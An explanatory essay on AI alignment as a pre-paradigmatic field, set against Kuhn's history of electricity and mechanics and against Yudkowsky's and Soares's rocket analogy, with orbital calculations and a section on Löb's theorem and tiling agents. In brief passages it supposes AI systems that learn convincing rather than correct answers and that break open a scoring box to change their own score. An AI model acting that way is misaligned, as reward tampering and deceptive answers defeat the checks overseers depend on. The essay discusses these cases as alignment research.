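# AI alignment compared with early physics and rocketry

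## What is a pre-paradigmatic science, and why is AI alignment called one?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Part of the difficulty comes from how engineers now build AI. In deep learning, they run a large neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights, on examples or tasks and change the weights a little at a time to reduce a measured error or raise a reward. Nobody programs the resulting behaviour line by line. If engineers reward a system for answers that people rate highly, it may learn to give correct answers or convincing ones, and engineers cannot always tell which from the ratings alone.

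Some researchers compare AI alignment with mechanics before Isaac Newton. They argue that people can build powerful machines but lack the concepts needed to aim them. The best-known version of the comparison is a dialogue about engineers who try to reach the Moon without calculus or a theory of gravity. The comparison reflects a more general claim that alignment is "pre-paradigmatic". The term goes back to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science.

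A paradigm in Kuhn's sense begins with a concrete scientific achievement. In the book's second chapter, *The Route to Normal Science*, he describes such an achievement as impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. It supplies their concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a solution. A field is pre-paradigmatic while its members share no such achievement and still dispute the field's foundations.

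### Electricity before and after Franklin

Kuhn's fullest example is the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century. There were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters, although most of them read one another's work. One group took attraction and the generation of electricity by rubbing as the basic facts, treated repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction as long as they could. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic but had just as much trouble with conduction. Another group started from conduction and pictured electricity as a fluid running through materials, but struggled to explain attraction and repulsion.

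The lack of a common theory affected even what people wrote down. Early catalogues of electrical effects almost never mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bounce seemed to be a mechanical effect. Kuhn describes a related problem in optics before Newton. Each writer felt obliged to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and argued with the other schools as much as he studied light.

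The Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge, did much to end the rivalry among the electricians. Several of the fluid theorists reasoned that it should be possible to bottle a fluid, and their efforts led to the jar in the early 1740s. Benjamin Franklin set out to explain it, and his success was the most effective argument for his theory, although the theory never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Kuhn thinks such gaps are normal. In his view, a new paradigm has to look better than its competitors, but at the start most of its success is promised rather than achieved.

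Over the next decades, electricians found few new kinds of phenomena, but their work changed a great deal. They built far more sensitive detectors and learned to measure charge reliably. Earlier experimenters had weighed electrical forces on ordinary pan balances and found no simple regularity. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb knew from the theory to look for the force between small charged particles at a distance, and he designed an instrument to measure it. Researchers began to write short articles for one another, whereas Franklin had written a book for anyone interested. The older schools died out. According to Franklin, Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, lived to see himself the last of his sect, apart from one pupil.

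Kuhn calls this kind of puzzle-solving within an accepted paradigm normal science. Researchers measure the facts that the paradigm makes important, bring its predictions and the observations into closer agreement, and fill gaps in the theory. For instance, Newton's law of gravitation contains a constant whose value he never needed for his own problems, and nobody devised an apparatus that could determine it for a century after his *Principia*. Normal science does not aim at novelty, Kuhn writes in the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, but it keeps turning up phenomena that nobody suspected. A result that contradicts what the paradigm leads researchers to expect is an anomaly. Researchers resolve most anomalies through ordinary work, but when serious ones persist, the field may lose confidence and enter a crisis. Revolutions, in which a new paradigm replaces the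 old one, usually follow such a crisis. Optics changed paradigms twice in this way, from Newton's particles of light to waves in the early nineteenth century and from waves to photons in the early twentieth.

### What a paradigm consists of

In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn conceded that he had used the word "paradigm" loosely. One sympathetic reader had counted at least twenty-two senses of it, and Kuhn now kept two. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything the members of a scientific community share, including beliefs, values and techniques. In the narrow sense, which he thought was the deeper one, it is a concrete solved problem that members learn from and imitate. He introduced the word "exemplar" for this narrow sense.

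Mechanics shows why Kuhn gave exemplars so much weight. Any physics student can recite f = ma, force equals mass times acceleration, but the formula is more a template than something one can apply directly. For a body falling freely through a distance s, it becomes mg = m(d²s/dt²), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a simple pendulum of length l at an angle θ, it becomes mg sin θ = −ml(d²θ/dt²). For a gyroscope, the original formula is hard to recognise. Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but could not do the problems at the end. They lack practice in seeing a new situation as similar to one already solved, and they get it by working through exemplars. A field could therefore agree on its definitions and slogans and still have no paradigm in the narrow sense.

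In the postscript, Kuhn also corrected the idea that a pre-paradigmatic field has no paradigms, saying that each of the competing schools has one. In his revised account, a field matures when it acquires a particular kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and ensures that a clever researcher will succeed. Alignment already has several research frameworks, each with its own following, which is roughly what Kuhn's account would lead one to expect of a pre-paradigmatic field.

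Kuhn's dates fit less well with the comparison to mechanics before Newton. In *The Route to Normal Science*, he says that the study of motion was pre-paradigmatic before Aristotle and that medieval students of motion had a working paradigm. Newton gave optics its first generally accepted paradigm, but the new mechanics of the seventeenth century replaced an established one. A field's concepts can therefore be inadequate to its task, as those of mechanics were before Newton, without the field being pre-paradigmatic.

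### Three claims in one label

Someone who calls alignment pre-paradigmatic may mean that its researchers disagree about fundamentals, that the field lacks basic concepts, or that no result is yet widely accepted as a model for further work. Each of these conditions has occurred without the others in the history of science, though people tend to conflate them.

Disagreement about basic questions does a field little harm when its researchers share tools or ideas they can keep using. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist. But, as Kuhn points out, they shared the tools that John Dalton's atomic theory had given them, such as the rule that elements combine in constant proportions by weight, and they continued their research. Researchers studying electricity disagreed in a similar way after 1759, when Robert Symmer proposed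 that electricity was two fluids, rather than one as Franklin held. They soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two theories, and both camps kept using what the theories had in common.

The same electricians show that a field can unite around an achievement while important concepts are still missing. Researchers working within Franklin's paradigm developed the concept of electrical capacity, and a refined notion of electric tension to go with it, only after the field had accepted his theory.

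Research on automated planning in AI, as described in Burfoot's draft book *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011), illustrates how a field can have agreed problems and a common language but still lack an exemplar, a success to build on. For decades, researchers used a formalism called STRIPS, which represents the world as a list of statements, such as that a certain truck is in Miami, and each action by the statements it requires, adds and deletes. They also shared a set of benchmark problems, such as delivering packages with the least time and fuel. But theorists proved that even the basic problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case probably does not exist, and Burfoot suspected that scores improved because systems were designed around peculiarities of the benchmarks. This is a harsh view of planning research, and Burfoot had a rival programme to promote.

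Burfoot called AI as a whole "a field without a paradigm", and cited the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, as evidence. In a mature science, the early chapters of a textbook support the later ones. In this book, the early chapters on search and constraint satisfaction had little to do with the later ones on language, perception and robotics, so a robotics specialist could skip half the book without losing anything.

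Burfoot proposed that researchers should compete at compressing large bodies of data. He predicted that the best compressor of English text would far outperform specialised systems when reused for tasks such as translation. Deep-learning models trained to predict text, a task mathematically close to compression, have since largely borne out this prediction, though they have enormous numbers of weights and he had expected compact models. Even if Burfoot was right about the state of AI in 2011, his diagnosis gave no indication of how long that state would last.

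### Who uses the label for alignment

The research group Dovetail works on agent foundations, which is mathematical research on what goal-directed reasoning is, mostly independent of how anyone builds an AI. Dovetail's short definition, *Pre-paradigmatic*, applies the word to agent foundations and to alignment more generally, meaning that they lack generally agreed concepts, theories and methods. It adds that the field does have an agreed cluster of phenomena and problems for which it is trying to find a paradigm. The lack of agreed concepts is why Dovetail frames many of its problems as a search for definitions, or as "deconfusion", which means making a problem statable without contradiction or vagueness before anyone tries to solve it.

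Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, came to call the field pre-paradigmatic from reading papers. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time or memory a computation needs, a reader does not have to know who wrote a paper. The result is usually one of a few types, such as a new algorithm or a proof that no algorithm can beat a certain limit, and anyone trained in the field knows how each type bears on the whole. With new alignment research, Shimi found that the author's name and some keywords were his best guide to which school it belonged to. This resembles Kuhn's account of the early researchers of electricity, and the problem is a lack of shared standards more than a lack of concepts.

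Shimi granted the benefits of a paradigm but argued against pushing all of alignment into a single one. He saw two ways to do that. Researchers could build the field around a fundamental abstraction such as agency, hoping that fully understanding it would make alignment easy. But first paradigms have seldom suited the questions that later ones treat as fundamental, and the progression has taken decades at best and sometimes centuries, which is too slow if powerful AI may come soon. Or researchers could settle on assumptions about what kind of AI they are dealing with and what it means for that AI to behave well. Everyone would then have a well-defined problem, but it might be the wrong one. He preferred to let several paradigms coexist and to sort research by whether it clarifies what "AI" will mean, clarifies what "well-behaved" means, or tries to solve the problem given some answer to both.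 One commenter objected that this scheme was also an attempt to make alignment paradigmatic, though a looser one, and Shimi largely agreed.

Other people in the field doubt that "pre-paradigmatic" has much precise meaning there. In a public discussion of the label, one participant complained that most people who use it do not seem to have read Kuhn, and that he could not tell what they meant. He had given up the goal of "becoming paradigmatic" and instead wanted a field that could form a paradigm, notice when it fails and form another. A second participant doubted that alignment researchers agree on who does good work, and could think of relatively few results that counted as progress even by that participant's own standards. These are impressions that no survey supports, but they address the claim about general assent more directly than any argument about concepts does.

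### Does Kuhn's scheme hold up?

The main doubt about the scheme is that it rests on cases Kuhn chose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* traces the change of view that led to it to 1947, when he was helping to prepare a Harvard course that taught science through historical cases. Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, has said that a study could change his mind if it defined "paradigm" and "normal science" measurably and tested them on data since the 1960s. He also questions whether an account of discovery-driven sciences fits a field with a practical goal.

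According to *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002), an article in the history-of-science journal *Endeavour*, historians no longer regard even Franklin's ideas about electricity as a revolution. They still consider them important, but as one stage in the long evolution of electrical theory. This casts doubt on the idea of a sudden conversion, though Kuhn himself said that such transitions are seldom as abrupt as his outline suggests. It casts less doubt on the only contrast needed to call alignment pre-paradigmatic, which is between the electricians of the 1730s, who had no common starting point, and those of the 1780s, who did.

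Kuhn's 1969 postscript contains the best reply to the charge that he hand-picked his cases. He admitted there that his original account was circular, since he had defined a paradigm as what a scientific community shares and a scientific community as the people who share a paradigm. He proposed identifying the community first, without mentioning paradigms, by looking at who attends the same specialist conferences, who circulates drafts to whom and who cites whom, and only then asking what its members have in common. An investigator could then check the scheme on cases that Kuhn did not select. For alignment, the investigator would check whether a community identified in this way trains its newcomers on the same solved problems.

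## What does the rocket comparison claim?

*The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a dialogue about reaching the Moon without calculus or a theory of gravity. It explains why researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which published the dialogue, worked on abstract mathematics instead of the AI systems of the day. The fictional world of the dialogue has aircraft, and rockets that usually explode.

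Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, whose initials are also MIRI. Alfonso, a sceptic, has heard that she worries about "spaceplanes" and guesses that she fears high winds, villains, or the malevolent celestial spirits that newspapers write about. She actually worries that if engineers point a rocket at the Moon and launch it, it won't get there. She thinks it doesn't matter who launches it, because nobody knows how to aim a rocket at any celestial body. She accepts that there are other safety problems, but considers this one the most urgent because she expects it to take the most work in total.

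Alfonso would aim at the Moon, go up and let the pilot adjust. When he asks whether Beth can prove that this would fail, she admits she can't. Her institute can't do realistic calculations, so it studies drastically simplified problems. One, which she calls "tiling positions", is to find a speed and angle at which an ideal cannon, on a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere, would fire a ball that circles the Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody intends to fire spaceplanes out of cannons. Beth knows this, but she uses cannons because mathematicians can already calculate where a cannonball lands, while for a rocket with realistic thrust and air friction they can't even rule out a square path around the Earth.

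The institute also works on "logical undiscreteness", which readers will recognise as calculus. It gets from a changing acceleration to a changing position by adding up smaller and smaller steps. Alfonso supposes it is a tool for pilots who cannot add up their course corrections fast enough. Beth says he is assuming too direct a link between her mathematics and rocket designs. She wants to be able to describe a curved path at all, so that one person can claim that a design does something and another can show that it does not. Dovetail, too, sees this deconfusion as the task of agent foundations.

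### Reaching space and steering through it

The comparison is older than the dialogue. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used it in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* (2015) to separate several kinds of work that people tend to group together as AI safety. He imagined a world that had developed flight before calculus and celestial mechanics, and asked what its people would have to do to land safely on the Moon.

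They would have to build a rocket that reaches escape velocity, the speed at which it never falls back, and keep it from exploding on the way. Soares counts strong materials, escape systems and life support as safety engineering, which he thinks is inseparable from building the rocket. His examples for AI include making the insides of software easier to inspect and ensuring that systems fail gracefully. The travellers would also have to choose a landing site, which corresponds to deciding what people should use a powerful AI for, and find a path to it from the Earth, which corresponds to alignment.

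Soares argues that plotting a rocket's course may require theory that building the rocket does not. With enough tenacity and money, a civilisation might reach space by trial and error and only then discover that it could not steer to a particular place. He also imagines a planet under permanent cloud, where people can see only the Sun and the Moon. They might understand motion on the ground well without knowing that the same laws hold in space.

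However, building a rocket and aiming it are not entirely separate problems. In a version revised in January 2016, Soares acknowledges that calculus helps people reach escape velocity as well as steer, and that some of MIRI's mathematics might likewise make AI more capable as well as easier to align. If so, a civilisation that needs the missing theory to build a good rocket will develop it for that reason, and the gap between building and aiming will be smaller.

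### What stands for what

| In the rocket story | In AI |
|---|---|
| Getting a rocket to escape velocity | Making AI systems more capable |
| Choosing where on the Moon to land | Deciding what to use a powerful AI for |
| Finding a path to the Moon | AI alignment |
| The cannonball that circles the Earth ("tiling positions") | Tiling agents: AI systems that build successors with the same goals, which do the same in turn |
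| "Logical undiscreteness", or calculus | Logical uncertainty: reasoning about mathematical claims that one has not had time to prove |
| Mathematics in which rockets fly only in straight lines | Theories of rational agents that know every logical consequence of what they believe |
| Hitting the Moon if fuel and winds were no concern | Making an enormously powerful computer reliably pursue one simple goal |
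| Steering fins, which work only at low altitude | Corrections that work only while an AI is relatively weak |

Soares states most of these correspondences outright. The dialogue is set entirely in the rocket world, so readers have to supply the AI side themselves. "Tiling positions" is a pun on tiling agents, and "logical undiscreteness" on logical uncertainty. The row about steering fins is an interpretation. Beth says only that fins may stop working high up, and that a pilot can make corrections when already on a good course but can't turn around, as an aeroplane can, when badly off course.

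Soares explains the comparison most fully for logical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about whether an unproven theorem is true. In his view, the best theories of rational agency describe agents that have no such uncertainty, so the theories do not apply to any AI that engineers could build. Somebody who relies on them is like a navigator whose mathematics allows only straight lines, and who therefore misjudges where every real path leads. No one expects an AI to cause a disaster because it is bad at estimating whether a theorem is true.

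Soares uses the simple goal in the table as his benchmark for progress. He supposes that researchers have an extremely powerful computer with internet access, an automated factory and a lot of money. If they could program the computer to reliably produce as much diamond as possible, he thinks they would have done a large share of alignment research, even though nobody wants a world full of diamonds. He thinks learning to steer a rocket confidently in any direction is harder than then steering it to a particular spot on the Moon.

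Some readers of Soares's essay found this odd. One pointed out that people often program computers to do things without regard to human welfare, and that route-finding software does not take over construction equipment to build a shorter road. A reply in the same discussion said that cases where an AI reliably pursued a known but inhumane goal were only a small minority of the disasters that worried MIRI. Developers might not understand how a system represents its goals, for example, or an initially safe system might become unsafe after changing itself. In the rocket comparison, the fear is mostly that a rocket will end up somewhere nobody chose, rather than that somebody will aim it accurately at the wrong place.

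### The argument in steps

Beth makes her case piecemeal, as answers to Alfonso. Her reasoning amounts to this:

1. Anybody who could land a rocket on the Moon by design could easily work out how to put an ideal cannonball into orbit.
2. Nobody can work out how to put an ideal cannonball into orbit.
3. Therefore nobody can land a rocket on the Moon by design.
4. A plan that merely sounds plausible, and that nobody has convincingly shown to fail, has roughly a 0% chance of reaching the Moon.
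5. A plan that people understand clearly, and that should definitely work in good conditions, deserves at most about 85% confidence.
6. Therefore the most useful work now is basic research that could turn a plan of the vague kind into one of the clear kind.

Step 3 follows from the first two. Beth argues for step 1 by saying that the orbit is a much simpler and more sharply stated problem than a Moon launch. This is convincing for people who aim by calculation. But a civilisation could also fire a great many rockets, adjusting each one based on where the earlier ones went, and it might get good at hitting the Moon without ever asking about orbits. Beth does not discuss this approach. It is a separate question whether AI developers could survive enough failures to learn this way.

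Step 2 is true in the story because Yudkowsky wrote it that way. For AI, the corresponding claim is that researchers could not solve problems such as tiling agents, which was a fair description of the field in 2018. The correspondence needs defending, because failing to solve a simple problem is alarming only if competent people would find it easy, and nobody is yet known to be able to align a very powerful AI. Readers can confirm step 1 for rockets because they know how the physics turned out, but they have no such knowledge of AI. The dialogue gives no independent argument that tiling agents are the equivalent of the orbit.

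Yudkowsky's character Beth says that solving the cannonball problem might teach her something fundamental, then adds "Or maybe not!" Soares also admits uncertainty about which topics to study. He notes that with hindsight, it is easy to tell the early rocket theorists to invent calculus and study gravitation, but at the time these subjects would have competed with the aether and Aristotelian physics, and it might not have been obvious which were dead ends.

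Beth only partly supports step 4. When she tells designers that a rocket pointed at the Moon may not end up there, they reply that theirs will not have that problem. Their plans are too vague to refute, so failing to refute one is very weak evidence that it will work. This is a good point, and it applies well beyond rocketry. But it does not show that such plans nearly always fail. For that, Beth also relies on celestial rocketry being unusually hard, even compared with building rockets that do not explode, and she asserts this without support. She does allow that no probability should be exactly zero.

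The 85% in step 5 is not derived; Beth offers it as a subjective figure, "or something in that vicinity", for the best case. The idea behind it is reasonable, since a proof about a rocket in a vacuum leaves out the wind, the fuel and the plumbing. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a post written at the alignment company Conjecture, makes a related objection to the dialogue. It argues that Newtonian mechanics would help a great deal with a first trip to the Moon but would not be sufficient, because there were many other problems to solve. On that view, even a clear plan for the path might deserve much less than 85%.

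Step 6 also assumes that people can do the basic research before they know what the machine will look like. A commenter on Soares's essay compared this to philosophers in tenth-century China using what they knew about fire arrows to do safety research for the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon. The reply was that MIRI's work was more like Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity, which would have been difficult, but much easier than doing safety engineering for a rocket that nobody would build for a thousand years. The reply works for rockets because gravity acts the same way on an arrow, a cannonball and a Saturn V, but it works for AI only if some equally general theory covers whatever systems engineers build.

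### Putting the cannonball into orbit

Beth's cannonball problem has a short solution, so readers can check what solving it would involve. Suppose the cannon fires horizontally. After a time t, the ball has fallen ½gt², where g, the acceleration due to gravity, is 9.81 metres per second squared. In the first second, it falls 4.9 metres.

Meanwhile the ground curves away beneath it. On a sphere of radius R, the surface lies about x²/2R below a horizontal line at a distance x from the starting point. A ball with speed v covers x = vt, so the ground drops by v²t²/2R. The ball gets no closer to the ground if the two distances are equal:

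½gt² = v²t²/2R, and so v = √(gR).

With the Earth's mean radius of 6,371 km, this gives 7.9 km/s. The ball travels 7,900 metres in a second, and over that distance the ground drops by 7,900² ÷ (2 × 6,371,000), or 4.9 metres. After a second the ball is again moving parallel to the ground below it, so the same thing happens in the next second. It returns to the cannon after about 84 minutes.

The solution needs little mathematics. It requires knowing that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time, that a ball keeps its sideways motion unless something acts on it, and that "down" means towards the centre of the Earth wherever the ball is. A competent geometer who had those ideas could solve the problem in an afternoon without inventing calculus. This supports Beth's diagnosis, because people who cannot solve a problem this easy must be missing a concept, and more computing power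 or better cannons would not help them.

But solving the cannonball problem is not enough to reach the Moon. The ball skims the surface, where the strength of gravity barely changes, so the calculation leaves out how gravity weakens with distance, which a trip to the Moon depends on. Anyone who can calculate how to reach the Moon can also solve the cannonball problem, as step 1 requires. Solving this benchmark would show that the theorists had begun to understand motion in the heavens, but they would still have a good deal left to discover.

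### Aiming at the Moon

In the dialogue, Beth rejects two ways of aiming at the Moon, and we can now check both with physics. To simplify the calculation, we assume the rocket gets all its speed at launch, as a cannonball does, and leaves straight up at Earth's escape velocity, 11.186 km/s. We also ignore air resistance and the gravity of the Moon and the Sun.

Gravity slows the rocket as it climbs. At a distance r from the centre of the Earth, its speed is √(2GM/r), where GM, the gravitational constant multiplied by the Earth's mass, is 398,600 km³/s². By the time it reaches the Moon's distance, it is down to 1.4 km/s. To find the flight time, one has to add up the time taken over each short stretch of a path on which the speed keeps changing, which is the sort of sum that "logical undiscreteness" is about. The result is

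t = (2/3)(r^(3/2) − R^(3/2)) / √(2GM).

The Moon's average distance is 384,400 km, so t is about 177,600 seconds, or a little over 49 hours. The Moon moves along its orbit at 1.02 km/s, so in that time it travels about 180,000 km, more than fifty times its own width. A rocket pointed straight at the Moon would therefore miss, and Beth is right to reject the idea.

Alfonso then makes a better suggestion, that engineers would aim at where the Moon will be when the rocket arrives, the way a hunter aims ahead of a flying bird. Beth replies that her institute considered this very early on and is "pretty sure" it does not work, but she gives no reason.

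On an airless Earth that does not rotate, engineers can reach the Moon by aiming a rocket straight at the Moon's future position, but they have to launch from directly beneath the point the Moon will reach 49 hours later. Gravity then pulls the rocket straight back along its path, slowing it without turning it, and the rocket and the Moon arrive together. From anywhere else, the path would bend, and the engineers would have to calculate the curve.

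The real Earth does rotate, and a point on the equator moves east at 0.465 km/s. The rocket keeps this sideways speed when it leaves. One might expect it to drift 0.465 × 177,600, or about 83,000 km, to the side, but the sideways speed falls in proportion to the rocket's distance from the Earth's centre, as a spinning skater slows when she stretches out her arms. The path swings east by an angle of

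2(u/v)(1 − √(R/r)),

where u is the speed of the ground and v the launch speed. The angle is 0.072 radians, or just over 4 degrees. At the Moon's distance, this puts the rocket about 28,000 km from its target, eight times the Moon's width. Engineers can cancel the error by tilting the launch about 2.4 degrees to the west. Alfonso, who believes that the Sun circles the Earth, would have no reason to do so.

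His larger difficulty is that he does not know how far ahead of the Moon to aim. If he assumed that the rocket kept its launch speed, he would expect it to arrive in about 9.4 hours and aim some 35,000 km ahead, which is 147,000 km short of where the Moon will be when the rocket arrives. If he used the mathematics of cannonballs, which treats gravity as equally strong at every height, he would conclude that the rocket climbs about 6,400 km and falls back. To get the right answer, he needs either a theory of how gravity weakens with distance or a record of earlier timed shots.

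To hit the Moon, he also has to get the launch speed right to within 3 or 4 metres per second, or about 0.03%, ignoring the Moon's gravity. If the rocket leaves at exactly 11.2 km/s instead of 11.186, it reaches the Moon's orbit after about 47 hours, when the Moon is still about 7,500 km away.

### What this does to the 0% claim

The 0% figure is close to the true chance that a single rocket fired in a random direction hits the Moon, because the Moon covers only about one part in 100,000 of the sky above the horizon. Beth says that a proposal without solid ideas behind it is equivalent to firing at random into the void, and the figure is fair for such a proposal.

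An estimate of 0% is also nearly right for proposals that are much better than random, so it is a poor guide to how much the engineers still have to learn. Suppose they aim the right distance ahead of the Moon, but the rocket could still end up anywhere within 28,000 km of the Moon's center, with every point in that circle equally likely. They would hit the Moon about once in 260 attempts, which also rounds to 0%. Yet they are in a very different position from engineers who point the rocket straight at the Moon. If their error comes from the Earth's rotation, it is the same every time, and seeing where the first rocket went would tell them which way to tilt the second.

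Aiming ahead of the Moon also passes Beth's own test. She says that if someone could prove a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum, adding steering jets might give it a nonzero chance of getting there in reality. A shot aimed accurately at where the Moon will be, fired from a still, airless Earth, is such a plan. So Beth was wrong to reject aiming ahead of the Moon outright, at least for the sort of idealised world her institute studies.

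Beth has a reasonable defence, because Alfonso does not propose an accurately led shot. He cannot sketch the path, he does not know the flight time, and when she asks for details, he says the real world is too complicated. The version that succeeds has a theory of gravity built into it through the number 49. Alfonso's plan as he states it probably does have almost no chance, even though the idea behind it is sound. The physics does refute the stronger claim that a plan nobody can yet explain rigorously must be the wrong kind of plan. Such a plan may be missing only a couple of numbers, which people can sometimes measure.

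The same calculations show how much steering it takes to correct a poor aim. Halfway through the flight time, the rocket is about 242,000 km from the Earth's centre and moving at 1.8 km/s. Correcting a miss of 28,000 km in the remaining time takes a sideways push of roughly 0.3 km/s. Correcting the 147,000 km miss caused by a bad guess at the flight time takes about 1.6 km/s, nearly as much as the rocket's speed at that point. This fits Beth's warning that a pilot in space can correct a course only if it is already good. How large an error the pilot can correct depends on how much fuel the rocket carries and how early the crew notice the error.

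*Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025) uses a rocket story to emphasize correction. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Turbulence and small fluctuations in thrust shift a rocket's angle slightly as it leaves the atmosphere, and by the time it reaches Mars it is millions of kilometres off course. Nobody can compute the launch angle precisely enough to prevent this, so physicists in that world could argue that the aiming problem is unsolvable. But a crew that keeps measuring its position and firing its engines does not need a perfect launch angle. Beth would not disagree, because she says she does not want a rocket so perfect that it needs no steering. She and Alfonso disagree about how much theory a crew needs before its corrections bring the rocket closer to the target.

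## What research did the comparison call for, and what came of it?

Beth thinks the crew needs a lot of theory, but people who lack a theory don't know which questions will lead them to it. To choose their questions, MIRI's researchers asked which problems would stay unsolved "even if the challenge were far simpler", as Soares put it in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). They imagined away one difficulty, such as the shortage of computing power or the complexity of human values, and asked whether they would then know what to do. If they still wouldn't, the obstacle was something else, probably a missing idea.

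MIRI then kept the problems that mathematicians could already work on, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve along the way, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. Soares thought few people would object to these filters. He expected more resistance to his claim that asking the question reliably uncovers problems whose solutions will help with whatever kind of AI software people build.

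### Poe, Shannon and the chess machine

Soares's main illustration is chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside it, arguing in part that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine like Charles Babbage's follows necessarily from the one before, but no move in chess does.

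In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a program could play perfect chess if it had unlimited computation. The program lists every legal move, every reply, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Then it works backwards. A position is worth as much as the best position that can follow it if the program is to move, and as much as the worst if the opponent is to move. The program picks the move that leads to the highest value. Each step follows necessarily from the one before, as Poe said it must, but the program can still respond to anything the opponent does because it has worked out every answer in advance.

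No computer could run this program, since Shannon estimated around 10¹²⁰ possible games. Soares counts forty-six years from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, which used heuristics and approximations to beat the world champion. But someone who knew only what Poe knew could not have started writing a practical chess program, because they would not have known what it should approximate.

On this view, much of AI had already reached Shannon's stage by 2015. Suppose an indestructible box shows a computer pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. With unlimited computation, a program could treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that don't fit its observations, and give the answers the remaining programs predict will score best. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the highest-scoring plan is probably to break it open and change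 the score.

Soares's diamond-making computer has no such box. It has to predict the world each plan would produce and count the diamond in it. But the hypotheses in the brute-force method are opaque programs that output sensor readings, with nothing inside labelled "carbon". Even if the programmers find a way to label the carbon atoms, the computer may then discover that atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and revise its model so that the label no longer applies to anything. Soares said that nobody knew how to write this program, even for a computer the size of Jupiter, and that alignment was therefore still where chess was in 1836.

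MIRI came to call work on such problems deconfusion. The history of probability shows what it can achieve. In 1889, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random. Under the axioms Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933, one has to specify the possible outcomes and their probabilities before asking anything else, so Bertrand's question becomes three separate questions, each with an easy answer.

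Soares's precedents include Kolmogorov and Shannon, as well as Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out a theory of computation before there were computers. These are all successes, and Soares does not count the failed attempts at foundations, so his examples show that such work can prove useful decades later but not how often it does.

He also does not claim that engineers need foundations to build powerful systems. He thinks neural-network researchers could have got quite far without probability theory, but would have had a harder time saying when their methods fail. As an example, he cites a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One resulting circuit did not oscillate by itself, but used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If the experimenters had tested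 it only in a simulation that left out radio, they would never have found the problem.

### Can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does?

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* said that the largest number of tractable questions came from trying to design an agent that reliably pursues any objective at all. One was how tiling agents, named after the repeating tiles on a floor, could approve their successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this question in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013).

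Consider an agent that acts only when it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It is thinking about building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The parent can read the successor's design and prove this:

*Whatever the successor does, T proves that it is safe.*

But to approve the successor, it has to prove this:

*Whatever the successor does is safe.*

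The parent relies on T for everything, but it cannot in general prove that if T proves a statement, the statement is true. The logician Martin Löb showed this in what is now called Löb's theorem: T can prove □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ", only if T can already prove φ.

The proof is short. Using a method of Kurt Gödel's, one can write a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ".

1. If T proves L, it can also prove that it has done so, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. From L and that fact, φ follows. T can go through this reasoning itself, so it can prove □L → □φ.
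2. Suppose T can also prove □φ → φ. Then it can prove □L → φ.
3. But "□L → φ" is just what L means, so T has proved L.
4. It can therefore prove □L, and by step 2 it can prove φ.

This works for any φ, including "launching this successor is safe". An agent that accepts "if I can prove that launching it is safe, then it is safe" can use the four steps to prove that launching it is safe without looking at the design. An agent that trusted its own proofs in general would therefore approve any successor.

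The parent could avoid the problem by checking each of the successor's actions itself. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a result that holds even if the parent can't predict what the successor will do, since otherwise there would be little point in building a smarter successor. They called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 MIRI report by Benja Fallenstein and Soares, discusses how an agent could reason reliably about its improved future versions.

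Another option is to give the parent an axiom that whatever T proves is true. It can then approve a successor that uses T alone, but that successor can only approve one that uses something weaker still. Each generation can prove less than its parent, and eventually the trust runs out. Researchers found systems in which trust never falls below a fixed level, but these had strange features. In one, the agents believe that the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. In another, their trust depends on an unspecified number that drops by one with each generation, and they never know whether it has reached zero.

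Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, but he did not show that such agents would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives some basic tiling results for updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

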